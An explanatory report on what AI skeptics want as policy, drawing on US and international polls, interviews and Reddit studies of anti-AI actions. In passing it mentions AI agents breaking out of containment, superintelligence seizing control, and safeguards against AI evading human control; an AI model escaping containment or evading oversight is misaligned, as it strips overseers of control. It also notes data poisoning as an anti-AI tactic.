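# What AI skeptics want as policy, from bans to regulation to redirection

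## Who counts as an AI skeptic, and four kinds of demand

Generative AI systems are trained on large amounts of human-made material to produce text, images, sound, video or code. They reached the general public in 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which drew 100 million users in two months. Opposition grew more slowly, but by 2026 the American opponents included parent groups, pastors, environmentalists, musicians, farmers and former Tea Party activists, according to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*. Roser's (2026) *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* compared five US surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were more excited than concerned.

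AI skeptics want different things done about AI, and the label "anti-AI" hides most of that variation. Early in 2026, developers at the social network Bluesky released Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds. It soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network, and news coverage attributed this to an anti-AI user base. In *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of Bluesky and its rival Mastodon about seven possible uses of generative AI and got few unconditional answers. The same person might welcome machine translation and reject a machine-written post. The interviews show that hostility to AI can be conditional, but the participants were volunteers, so the sample cannot show how common such views are.

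Most of the evidence on those conditions comes from the United States and the United Kingdom in 2025 and 2026. Attitudes elsewhere, in China for instance, are quite different.

### What makes someone a skeptic

An AI skeptic is a person who opposes how generative AI is now built, sold or used, whatever that person thinks of its abilities.

The definition covers only generative AI because "AI" is too broad a term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs and face matching as well as chatbots. Protesters also group different technologies together. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe posters at demonstrations that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. French pupils who blockaded their schools in 2026 were angry about the university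 admissions algorithm, among other things, but that anger alone does not make them AI skeptics.

The definition above does not depend on what people think AI can do, because sorting people by that view has worked badly. In late 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided skeptics into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it "is fake and it sucks". Riley (2024), himself a skeptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* with a list of skeptic groups that included cognitive scientists, linguists, teachers, novelists and self-described heirs of the Luddites. He thought only the last group came close to Newton's second camp. Some people on Riley's list like AI and distrust only the marketing. They count as skeptics under the definition above only if they also object to what companies are doing.

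Four groups do fit, and public debate often merges them.

Capability doubters think AI can do much less than its makers say. One of them, the investor Roger McNamee, describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as statistics applied to old data. He says they are helpful for some things but are sold as therapist, best friend and programmer all at once.

A much more mixed group objects to the harm AI is doing now, especially to jobs, art, children, energy supplies and privacy. People can object on these grounds without doubting that AI works. An illustrator, for example, may lose commissions to an image generator because clients find its pictures good enough.

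Moral and religious objectors oppose building AI at all. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Joe Allen, a writer who works with the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, calling it "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". Allen objects that engineers want to make an image of the human mind and then something greater, a de facto god. Better testing would not resolve this objection, since a system that worked perfectly would offend more. But some religious people accept AI within limits. Jeff Grenell, who trains pastors, tells his students that AI may write an outline but never the sermon. In 2025, he and other ministers signed a letter to the White House asking for AI to accelerate "responsibly".

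Other skeptics fear the technology's power. About 200 of them marched in San Francisco on March 21, 2026. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the march the largest AI safety protest in US history. Most of the marchers worried that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually all mental tasks, could take control of the world and kill everyone. McNamee thinks a statistical process could never do that, so he shares almost none of the marchers' premises even though they have a common opponent.

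One person can belong to several groups. In *The case against generative AI*, published in November 2026, the software writer Isaac Lyman gives more than fifty reasons to reject the technology. Lyman (2026) holds both that companies wildly exaggerate what AI can do and that AI is a tool to destroy the middle class. These claims can be compatible, because an employer who believes a sales pitch can cut staff whether or not the product works. Luccioni and LaCroix report that employers cited AI in more than 100,000 US job cuts in 2026.

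### Hard cases

Someone who uses a chatbot every day and wants strict rules for its maker is a skeptic if she thinks the company's present conduct is wrong. This combination is not rare. Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026) reported on a Pew poll in which American adults took an overwhelmingly negative view of AI while using it more than ever. Even in a 2026 study of visual artists cited by Luccioni and LaCroix, where 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all, at least 14% disliked it but had not ruled out using it.

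An illustrator who would license her drawings for training at a fair price doesn't object to AI itself. She still counts as a skeptic because companies now train on work like hers without asking. Her opposition would end if they asked and paid. A Mastodon user in the study by Mahinpei and colleagues took nearly this position, calling the social costs of generative AI "pretty indisputable" but allowing that a fair system of consent and compensation for training data could change some of those opinions.

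Safety researchers at AI companies are harder to classify. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) recounts an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Lin predicted that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable and said, "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI." Accepting that others have reason to be angry is different from opposing the work, and Lin continues to do that work, so on this evidence he is not a skeptic. A colleague who wanted the law to stop Anthropic's next model would be a skeptic, even while working for the same company.

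The last group is neighbors of proposed data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, learned that a developer would put one 300 yards from their home. They sued, and they funded a campaign to unseat three county officials who had backed it. A resident who would accept the same building in the next county objects only to the site and falls outside the definition of an AI skeptic. Developers do sometimes move projects. One withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. Bart Snyder's opposition extends somewhat beyond his own land ("If you're against data centers, we'll join forces"), but his stated worry is the water in his fishing pond. He is better described as an ally of AI skeptics than as one of them, and votes against data centers may include votes from people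 like him.

### Where capability doubt stands in December 2026

The strong form of capability doubt, which holds that language models only recombine text and cannot do hard intellectual work, is no longer tenable. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can deviate from its expected value. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) takes its title from a 2021 phrase that critics still use for language models. There has been progress outside mathematics too. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work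 is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025.

Gary Marcus, the best-known doubter of AI's capabilities, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but remains skeptical of AI elsewhere. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that a gifted mathematician steered the work for months. He adds that mathematics has an automatic checker, Lean, with a library of over two million lines, while most fields, including medicine and contract negotiation, have no equivalent. He concludes that AI remains too untrustworthy for many applications and too unprofitable for the money invested in it. His point about checkers is serious, but it doesn't fit easily with the freelance results. No proof checker grades those projects, and a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is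 hard to attribute to anything special about mathematics. Still, the agent fell short of the professional on most of those projects.

The evidence for doubt is strongest on reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter score requires a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly on each of four tries, and the same five models averaged 85.8% on it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

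The drop is partly arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get sixteen out of sixteen only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models score higher than this because their errors cluster on particular questions. Small differences between models still grow, and Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on the strict score.

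These numbers do not measure how often AI fails in ordinary use. The team kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which matter less for tasks like drafting a letter. People make mistakes too. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in each family, below the best models' single-try scores, and they did not have to answer sixteen times as the models did.

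So the remaining doubt is whether a system that can do a task will do it every time. This matters for policy because someone who believes AI cannot do the job may simply wait for customers to notice, while someone who believes it fails one time in twenty has reason to want testing, human sign-off and a company that pays for the failures.

Some critics no longer argue about what AI can do. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) argue that what matters is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Their objection is to present harms rather than to a lack of capability, so benchmark scores cannot refute it.

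### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers try to keep very capable AI under human control and prevent it from causing catastrophes. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began publishing on such risks in the early 2000s, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now share the concern. For years most people in the field preferred technical work and private persuasion to protest. Safety groups, the organizations that campaign mainly on catastrophic or extinction risk, have since become more public. Safety researchers usually think AI is powerful, since a weak system that escapes control does little damage and people who expect AI to stay weak seldom enter the field. Events have also supported their view. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says the signs that would have alarmed even his most skeptical colleagues twenty years ago have now appeared, including AI agents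 that break out of containment and AI that solves major mathematical problems. Many skeptics consider warnings about catastrophe a sales tactic. McNamee thinks companies started talking about extinction because they had trillions to raise. Quite a few safety researchers are also skeptics, in that they oppose how companies now build AI, but they oppose it because they believe the claims about AI's power that other skeptics reject.

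### Four demands

The most direct demand is to ban the technology or something it needs. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data center construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". This is a moratorium, a halt that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A conditional prohibition lasts until someone shows a particular thing, for example that people can control the system. A use ban forbids one application, such as companion chatbots for children, but leaves the technology legal.

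Others would allow generative AI on conditions. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, favors light regulation but insists on protections for children. In 2025 she fought a provision in President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The US Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. Blocking state laws in this way is called federal preemption, though supporters and opponents also called the provision a moratorium, meaning a pause on state AI laws rather than on AI development. Much stricter conditions than Paxton's include mandatory safety standards, which are tests and safeguards that the law requires of developers, unlike voluntary commitments that companies can withdraw.

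People whose work or likeness goes into AI, or whose jobs it changes, tend to ask for consent, pay or a say. Hollywood actors went on strike in 2023 and won the right to decide whether studios make digital replicas of them, and to be paid if they do. The argument over training data is mostly about whether a company must get permission before using a work (opt-in) or may use it unless the owner objects (opt-out).

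Redirection policies change what AI is for and who controls it, not only how fast or safely it develops. One participant in the Bluesky and Mastodon interviews imagined a cooperative whose members pool their computers to run AI for their own needs, without depending on big companies.

A company can meet one of these demands in full without meeting the others. A chatbot could pass every safety test even if it was trained on novels without their authors' consent. If the company then licensed every novel, the chatbot could still be used mainly to monitor warehouse staff, which would not satisfy someone who wants redirection. Joe Allen would object to the chatbot in all of these cases.

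These demands are still compatible, and people hold them together. Jack Gardner, a 30-year-old bassist in Boise, Idaho, discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. He and his wife Cathryn, who teaches elementary school band, started a local group to call for AI legislation. The group is an affiliate of PauseAI, a safety group that wants to halt AI development, and has gathered 500 signatures on a petition to slow AI down. The couple combine a musician's grievance about consent, a call for rules, and support for a halt. These fit together because a halt gives time to write rules, and consent can be one of the rules. A forced-choice survey question, which makes people pick between two stated policies, would record only one of these wishes.

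## How many people want a ban, a pause or binding rules

About one in five American voters would choose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over mandatory safety standards, and about two in three would choose the standards. These figures come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group. Support for a ban or a pause was 63%, 64%, 69% and 82% on other questions, some in the same survey. Most of the difference comes from the other options people could choose.

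### What a poll can say about skeptics

Pollsters usually sample all adults or all likely voters, so their totals mix skeptics with enthusiasts and people who have hardly thought about AI. To show what skeptics want, pollsters have to split the answers by attitude toward AI.

Surveys usually measure attitudes to AI by asking whether it makes people feel more concerned or more excited. The "more concerned" majority is fairly recent. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share at only 37% of US adults in 2021, with nearly all of the rise since then between 2022 and 2023. This measure is a loose stand-in for skepticism. Someone whose main worry is that China will get ahead counts as concerned, though she may want American companies to build faster. The 37% who told Pew in 2026 that they felt both equally probably include people who object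 to how AI companies behave.

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters a similar question, and 56% were more concerned than excited. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), its published breakdown, splits the answers by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age, but not by concern about AI. The institute could add that split by counting what the concerned respondents chose, because the same people answered every question.

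Across the whole sample, 21% chose the ban over standards. If all of them were among the 56% who were concerned, ban supporters would make up 38% of concerned voters (21 ÷ 56), which is the highest possible share. Standards drew 66%, and the 44% who were not concerned could supply at most 44 of those points. At least 22 points therefore came from concerned voters, or 39% of them. So in the most extreme case the two policies nearly tie among concerned voters, and in any likelier case standards win. The limits are much looser for the most hostile voters, the 34% who called themselves "mostly concerned". Up to 62% of them could favor the ban, so a majority for it in that group is possible based on these tables.

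Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages about AI, found that respondents supported six government measures, such as a required "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Respondents had read material arguing that people should worry, which may have raised support in both groups, so the lack of a difference between the groups is more useful than the overall level of support.

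*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reports a similar result from its reanalysis of a telephone survey of 1,506 people, which the polling firm Forsa carried out for the German government in June 2023. In the paper's model, 42% saw AI as a risk, 37% as an opportunity and 21% as both. About 90% of the whole sample wanted legal requirements for AI, as did 90.5% of those who saw a risk, alone or alongside an opportunity. The model is a Bayesian network, which shows which answers help to predict others. In it, the choice between "risk" and "opportunity" explained none of the variation in support for legal requirements.

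People's attitude to AI was linked to how strict they thought the rules should be. Of those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European Union's planned AI regulation was not strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed. Party leaning also mattered more among people who saw AI as a risk. In that group, 95% of left-leaning respondents and 87% of right-leaning ones wanted legal requirements. In the model for people who saw AI as an opportunity, party leaning had no direct link to support.

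The German question allowed only a yes or no, and nine in ten people said yes, so the answers could not differ much between groups. It also did not include a ban as an option. Still, it is plausible that people who fear AI and people who like it agree that the law should cover it but disagree about how strict the law should be.

### The order of preference

Each voter in the AI Policy Institute's survey answered three questions, each comparing two of three policies. *AI Toplines* (2026), the institute's list of results, has the full wording. Under "no regulation", only users would be responsible for illegal acts, and developers would face no extra rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", the law would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and to stop AI from evading human control.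 The "ban" would leave existing chatbots legal but make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved that they would be safe.

| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

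The figures are percentages, listed in the order the policies are named. The remaining voters were unsure. The margin of error for the full sample is 4.2 points.

Majorities prefer standards to both the ban and no regulation, and they prefer the ban to no regulation. The order is the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents. A consistent ranking isn't guaranteed, because majority preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

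If people answered consistently, and setting aside the unsure, these totals imply that the ban is the first choice of between 13% and 21% of voters. The share can't exceed 21%, because only 21% picked the ban over standards. A few of them may like no regulation best, the ban next and standards least, but they would also have picked no regulation over standards. Only 8% did, which leaves at least 13% who like the ban best. The ban is the second choice of at least 29% of voters, because the 63% who chose it over no regulation and the 66% who chose standards over it add up to 129%.

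The share of voters who chose a ban over standards, 21%, is a better estimate of committed support than the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation, because a committed supporter sticks with the ban when a milder restriction is available. At least 42% of voters chose a ban over no regulation but not over standards. The choice between a ban and standards is also more realistic, since a ban would almost always compete with some set of rules in a real legislature. The AI Policy Institute interprets its 63% this way, as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

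The 21% figure may be too low. The survey described the standards generously, saying that models "would have to" incorporate guardrails against evading human control. Many people who want a halt want it because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that models won't evade human control. Voters who took the description at face value would have thought the standards offered the main benefit of a ban. If the question had said that the standards might not work, more people might have preferred to wait, though nobody can tell from this survey how many.

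The 21% figure also doesn't measure support for banning the AI that people already use. None of the three pairings offers that option, so someone who wants image generators off the market might choose the ban as the closest one or might be indifferent to it.

Given a choice between the ban and standards, 25% of voters without a college degree and 13% of graduates chose the ban. Men and women chose it at the same rate, 21%, but when the alternative was no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men preferred the ban.

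### How the alternative changes the answer

Asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, 82% of the same 1,007 voters agreed and 8% disagreed. Within two days, support for something close to a ban was therefore 82%, 63% or 21% in the same group, depending on the question. The proposals differ a little, since "smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today's" and "should not" is weaker than "illegal". A larger difference is that the 82% question had no alternative policy, the 63% question had an unpopular one, and the 21% question had a popular one. Support for a ban on local data centers similarly fell 19 points when the institute replaced the unregulated alternative with a regulated one.

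This helps in interpreting the best-known figures on support for a pause, which come from the Future of Life Institute, a safety group founded in 2014. It surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In that survey, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, and 73% wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% endorsed both, even though development cannot be paused and proceed slowly at the same time. These respondents probably wanted restraint in general and agreed with whichever form of it each question offered.

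In the 2025 survey, 40% wanted a halt to "expert-level" AI until it was safe and controllable, while 17% said nobody should ever develop it. That 17% is near the AI Policy Institute's 21%, though the questions differ and a permanent ban is the stricter position.

In February 2026 the group surveyed 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. According to *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 69% agreed that the law should prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The detailed results, *AI Principles* (2026), show that 45% agreed strongly and 24% somewhat, while 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed. This principle had the least support of the five about keeping humans in charge; 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down. Before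 this question, respondents had compared six pairs of statements that set human control and accountability against fast, lightly regulated development. They sided with human control each time, which probably made many of them more inclined to agree with the prohibition. No question made them choose between a prohibition and strict rules.

Both organizations are advocates. The Future of Life Institute published its 2026 poll alongside a declaration it had endorsed, and called the findings "a clear mandate for policymakers". The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent, but it chose the title "The AI Safety Majority", and the press release *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), about its January polls in competitive House districts and states, says voters "want lawmakers to act".

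Polls paid for by advocacy groups can still be accurate. The AI Policy Institute publishes its full question wording, and when it had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, the results were similar. Advocacy matters in the choice of questions. The group that backs a prohibition did not test it against standards, while the group that stresses standards did and found that more people preferred standards. Each headline result suits the organization that paid for it, so the full set of comparisons is more informative than any one of them.

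### What pollsters without a campaign find

In their polls, news organizations and universities mostly ask about the pace of AI or the amount of regulation, and seldom about a ban. Their results on pace are similar. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May.

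Pew gave people a "not sure" option, and 16% took it. The share answering "too quickly" was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but fewer people answered "about the right pace" (19%) or "too slowly" (2%). This suggests that people who answer "too quickly" hold their view more firmly, and that some who answer "about right" when there is no "not sure" option have no real view. The inference is tentative because the two polls were eight months apart.

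People who say AI is moving "too fast" may want a pause, stricter rules, slower adoption by their employer, or no government action. AP-NORC's 64% figure happens to match the Future of Life Institute's 64% for an immediate pause, but the two measure different things. About 8 in 10 AP-NORC respondents thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Roughly half said it of promoting technological innovation. Respondents could call every goal important, so these answers don't show what anyone would give up for them.

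The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that a growing number thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives.

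Offering a middle option changes such results substantially. In one Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favored a "careful" approach to AI when the only other choice was rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In another, people could also say that AI was moving at the right pace. 3 in 10 did, and 6 in 10 said "too quickly". Questions about harm show the same effect. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll cited in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 report, 44% expected more harm than good from AI and 38% expected the opposite. In the polling for *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of each. Only 31% of respondents said "more harm" in 2025. That rose to 39% in 2026, but 52% still chose "equal".

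Asking about hopes and fears separately reveals mixed feelings that a single question hides. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that 61% of US adults agreed they were anxious about AI and 48% agreed they were excited about what it could bring to their lives. These figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% of adults, and probably many more, felt both.

Surveys differ on which age group is most hostile to AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rises steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Gallup found nearly the opposite when it asked about harm, with 47% of adults under 30 saying AI does more harm than good, eight points above the public as a whole. The two surveys used different questions and different kinds of samples. The AI Policy Institute draws likely voters from web panels that people sign up for, and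 its margin of error covers chance in sampling but not the ways people who join such panels may differ from other voters. None of these surveys alone is enough to show that the young or the old lead the opposition to AI.

### Seven countries compared

People outside the United States also prefer caution, though how strongly varies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals instead of being asked outright what they value. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features independently, so they could isolate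 how much each one added to a proposal's chance of being picked.

Respondents' strongest preference was for safety over innovation, with proposals aimed at safety winning by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, more modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Yet Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulating AI, so a poll question about "regulation" alone will mix up support for regulation with support for restraint.

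Twelve points looks small beside the AI Policy Institute's results. When the institute asked Americans to choose between a focus on AI opportunity and a focus on safety review, 69% chose safety review and 19% chose opportunity. Part of the gap is technical, because people in a conjoint experiment weigh several features at once, and anyone who clicks at random pulls the result toward an even split. The institute's question also named cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks in the safety option, which surely increased support for it. Both methods show a lean toward safety, but its size depends heavily on the method.

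People in the experiment who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more and had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. This goes somewhat against the German finding that seeing a risk made no difference to support for legal requirements, probably because Lundgren and Tallberg measured degrees of agreement on a seven-point scale, while the German survey allowed only yes or no. In the seven-country study, left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation or to the kind people preferred. None of the proposals was a ban or a pause, so the study doesn't show how much support those would have outside the United States.

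### Broad support, low priority

After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what drove their vote. AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent," Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

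In a poll from before the election, few of the voters who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity treated it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. So about 7% of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. Roughly two thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue did not think it was likely to wipe out humanity.

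Broad support for AI rules can coexist with low priority even if everyone answers sincerely, because the questions measure different things. People can agree that AI needs rules without weighing it against other issues. Naming AI as the reason for their vote means ranking it above prices, health care and everything else, so a voter who ranks it fifth isn't counted. Some people surely don't mean what they tell pollsters about extinction, but the gap between support and priority doesn't prove it.

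Polls can also count concern about AI under other issues. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. If a pollster asked what drove his vote, he could reasonably answer "the economy". Standard lists of issues have no entry for the feeling that Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, described in Mills's account. He said voters weren't angry about one specific thing in AI but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

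The parties also give people little reason to vote based on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling it. A voter who cares a great deal about AI but sees no difference between the candidates will choose based on other issues, and will appear in the data as someone to whom AI didn't matter.

Because AI is a low priority for most voters, few will punish politicians for ignoring it. Low salience also means the polling figures can shift easily, since people who have not thought much about an issue are more open to whichever argument they heard last. Support for the same ban swung from 63% to 21% when only the alternative changed. Public opinion has more influence when AI doesn't have to compete with other issues, as on the local ballots of November 2026, where the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 contests.

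## What skeptics ask for in forums and public comments

People who comment in forums and open consultations are a self-selected sample who care enough to write something themselves, while polls also reach people who have barely thought about AI. The comments can show what committed skeptics demand and what reasons they give, but not how many people agree, because nobody knows what those who stayed silent would have written.

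Those who do speak up also vary widely in how much they say. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted 175,246 authors in 25 subreddits, or user-run discussion groups on Reddit, that discuss AI. About 73% wrote a single post, while 70 authors wrote more than 100 each. In one small subreddit about a single anti-AI tool, the tool's developer wrote more than half of the posts. Post counts therefore measure how active people are more than how many of them hold a view.

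### What people in these forums discuss doing

Of the 25 subreddits, 15 oppose AI, four support it, two are for debating it, and four cover AI in general. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from them, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. They searched the posts for 46 known tools and actions, which gave 23,913 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 3,312 posts in which users proposed, shared, asked about or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI.

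That definition is broad, and many of the people who posted may not be skeptics. About half of the 3,312 posts came from the four general communities, where most posts were about software that detects AI-written text, often in schoolwork. The 21 communities devoted to the dispute are a better guide to skeptics, though their totals include some posts by AI's defenders. The tools and campaigns people named there were usually for protecting artwork.

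| Kind of action | Mentions in the 21 communities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting images from AI training | 887 | 72% |
| Detecting AI content | 81 | 7% |
| Boycotts and moves to other platforms | 75 | 6% |
| Data poisoning | 66 | 5% |
| Blocking AI companies' web crawlers | 58 | 5% |
| Trapping web crawlers | 31 | 3% |
| Legal or regulatory means | 22 | 2% |
| Opting out of training | 12 | 1% |

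Two programs, Glaze and Nightshade, account for nearly all of the 887 mentions. Artists run their pictures through them before posting, to make the pictures less useful for training AI. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. Data poisoning, which means planting faulty material where AI companies collect training data, gets much more press than you would expect from its 66 mentions.

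An artist who uses Glaze enforces a refusal that companies did not ask for and might not have respected. In that sense, the software is a form of opt-in that artists can use without legislation. Website owners have done something similar on a larger scale. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and manages their traffic, had chosen to block AI crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for training. But these measures are a weak substitute for a rule. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that image protection weakens once the people training models adapt to it.

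Even AI's defenders seldom object to artists protecting their work. In the pro-AI communities, 14 posts criticized image protection and similar tools. Six doubted that the tools work, two said that artists are free to use them, and none opposed their use in principle. The sample is very small, but it is consistent with the idea that a creator's right to refuse is less controversial than the disputes around it.

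Most of the boycott mentions, 62 of 75, were of Cara, a social network for artists. Another 11 were of QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT, and two were of the safety group PauseAI. QuitGPT was also mentioned four times in the general communities. Half of the 22 legal mentions were of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an existing US law that copyright owners use to get copies taken down. Six were of petitions, and only five were of a proposed law, the Gen-AI Copyright Disclosure Act.

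### Why the count understates demands for law

The keyword search behind these figures finds posts about protective software more easily than it finds policy demands. Someone who protects a drawing will usually name Glaze or Nightshade, so the search will find the post. It will miss a post saying that Congress should make AI companies pay artists, which is a clear policy demand but names nothing on the search list. The figures therefore don't show that skeptics on Reddit care about software but not legislation.

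Zhang and colleagues checked for this by running their language model on 2,000 random posts that the search had not matched. They estimate that the search caught essentially all posts about image protection, but only 9% of those about opting out and 2% of those in a leftover category for other actions. These estimates are rough because the search left about 908,000 posts unmatched, so each relevant post found in the sample represents about 450. Even so, the search clearly undercounted opting out and other actions. The study is good evidence that people who name a tool prefer protecting pictures to poisoning data, but it doesn't reliably show how many want a law.

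The search also covered only titles and opening posts. The researchers read the comments for just 465 discussions of nine tools. Much of the arguing on Reddit happens in the comments, so they would usually have missed a demand that came up only there.

The choice of communities also affects the counts. Three of the 15 anti-AI subreddits are named for art or artists, and they supplied 24% of that group's posts, while r/AIDangers supplied 3%. With a different mix, PauseAI might have had more than two mentions and Glaze fewer than 415. Older tools have also had more time to be mentioned, and Glaze had been out for more than three years when the data ended. People can cancel a ChatGPT subscription without posting about it, so the 15 mentions of QuitGPT don't measure how many people joined the boycott.

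Many posts in these communities contain no demands. The researchers classed 30% of posts in the 21 communities as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, compared with 4.4% in the general communities. The rate was 29% in anti-AI communities and 36% in pro-AI ones, but individual subreddits vary so much that the difference could be due to chance. Nearly half of the toxic posts in anti-AI communities attacked people who use or defend AI, rather than the systems or the companies. Within the same subreddit, people who discussed concrete actions were less likely than others to post toxic content.

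### The conditions behind "anti-AI"

People who post in forums seldom explain what would change their minds. Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed Bluesky and Mastodon users and asked what would make each use of AI, from correcting a post's grammar to summarizing a whole feed, more or less acceptable. One participant began with the position "AI bad!" and said their view had changed by the end. Another decided they were "not as anti-AI as I might have thought."

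Participants set conditions on the technology itself, how a platform introduces it, and what people use it for. One participant would not accept AI hosted by Google, Microsoft or Meta, and another preferred a small model running locally to one that would send private messages to an outside company. People wanted to be able to turn a feature off, and they wanted generated images labeled. One participant was happy to have AI shorten an announcement, but not something a person had poured their heart into. Another saw little point in summaries of friends' posts but wanted AI to sort distressing material before human moderators had to look at it.

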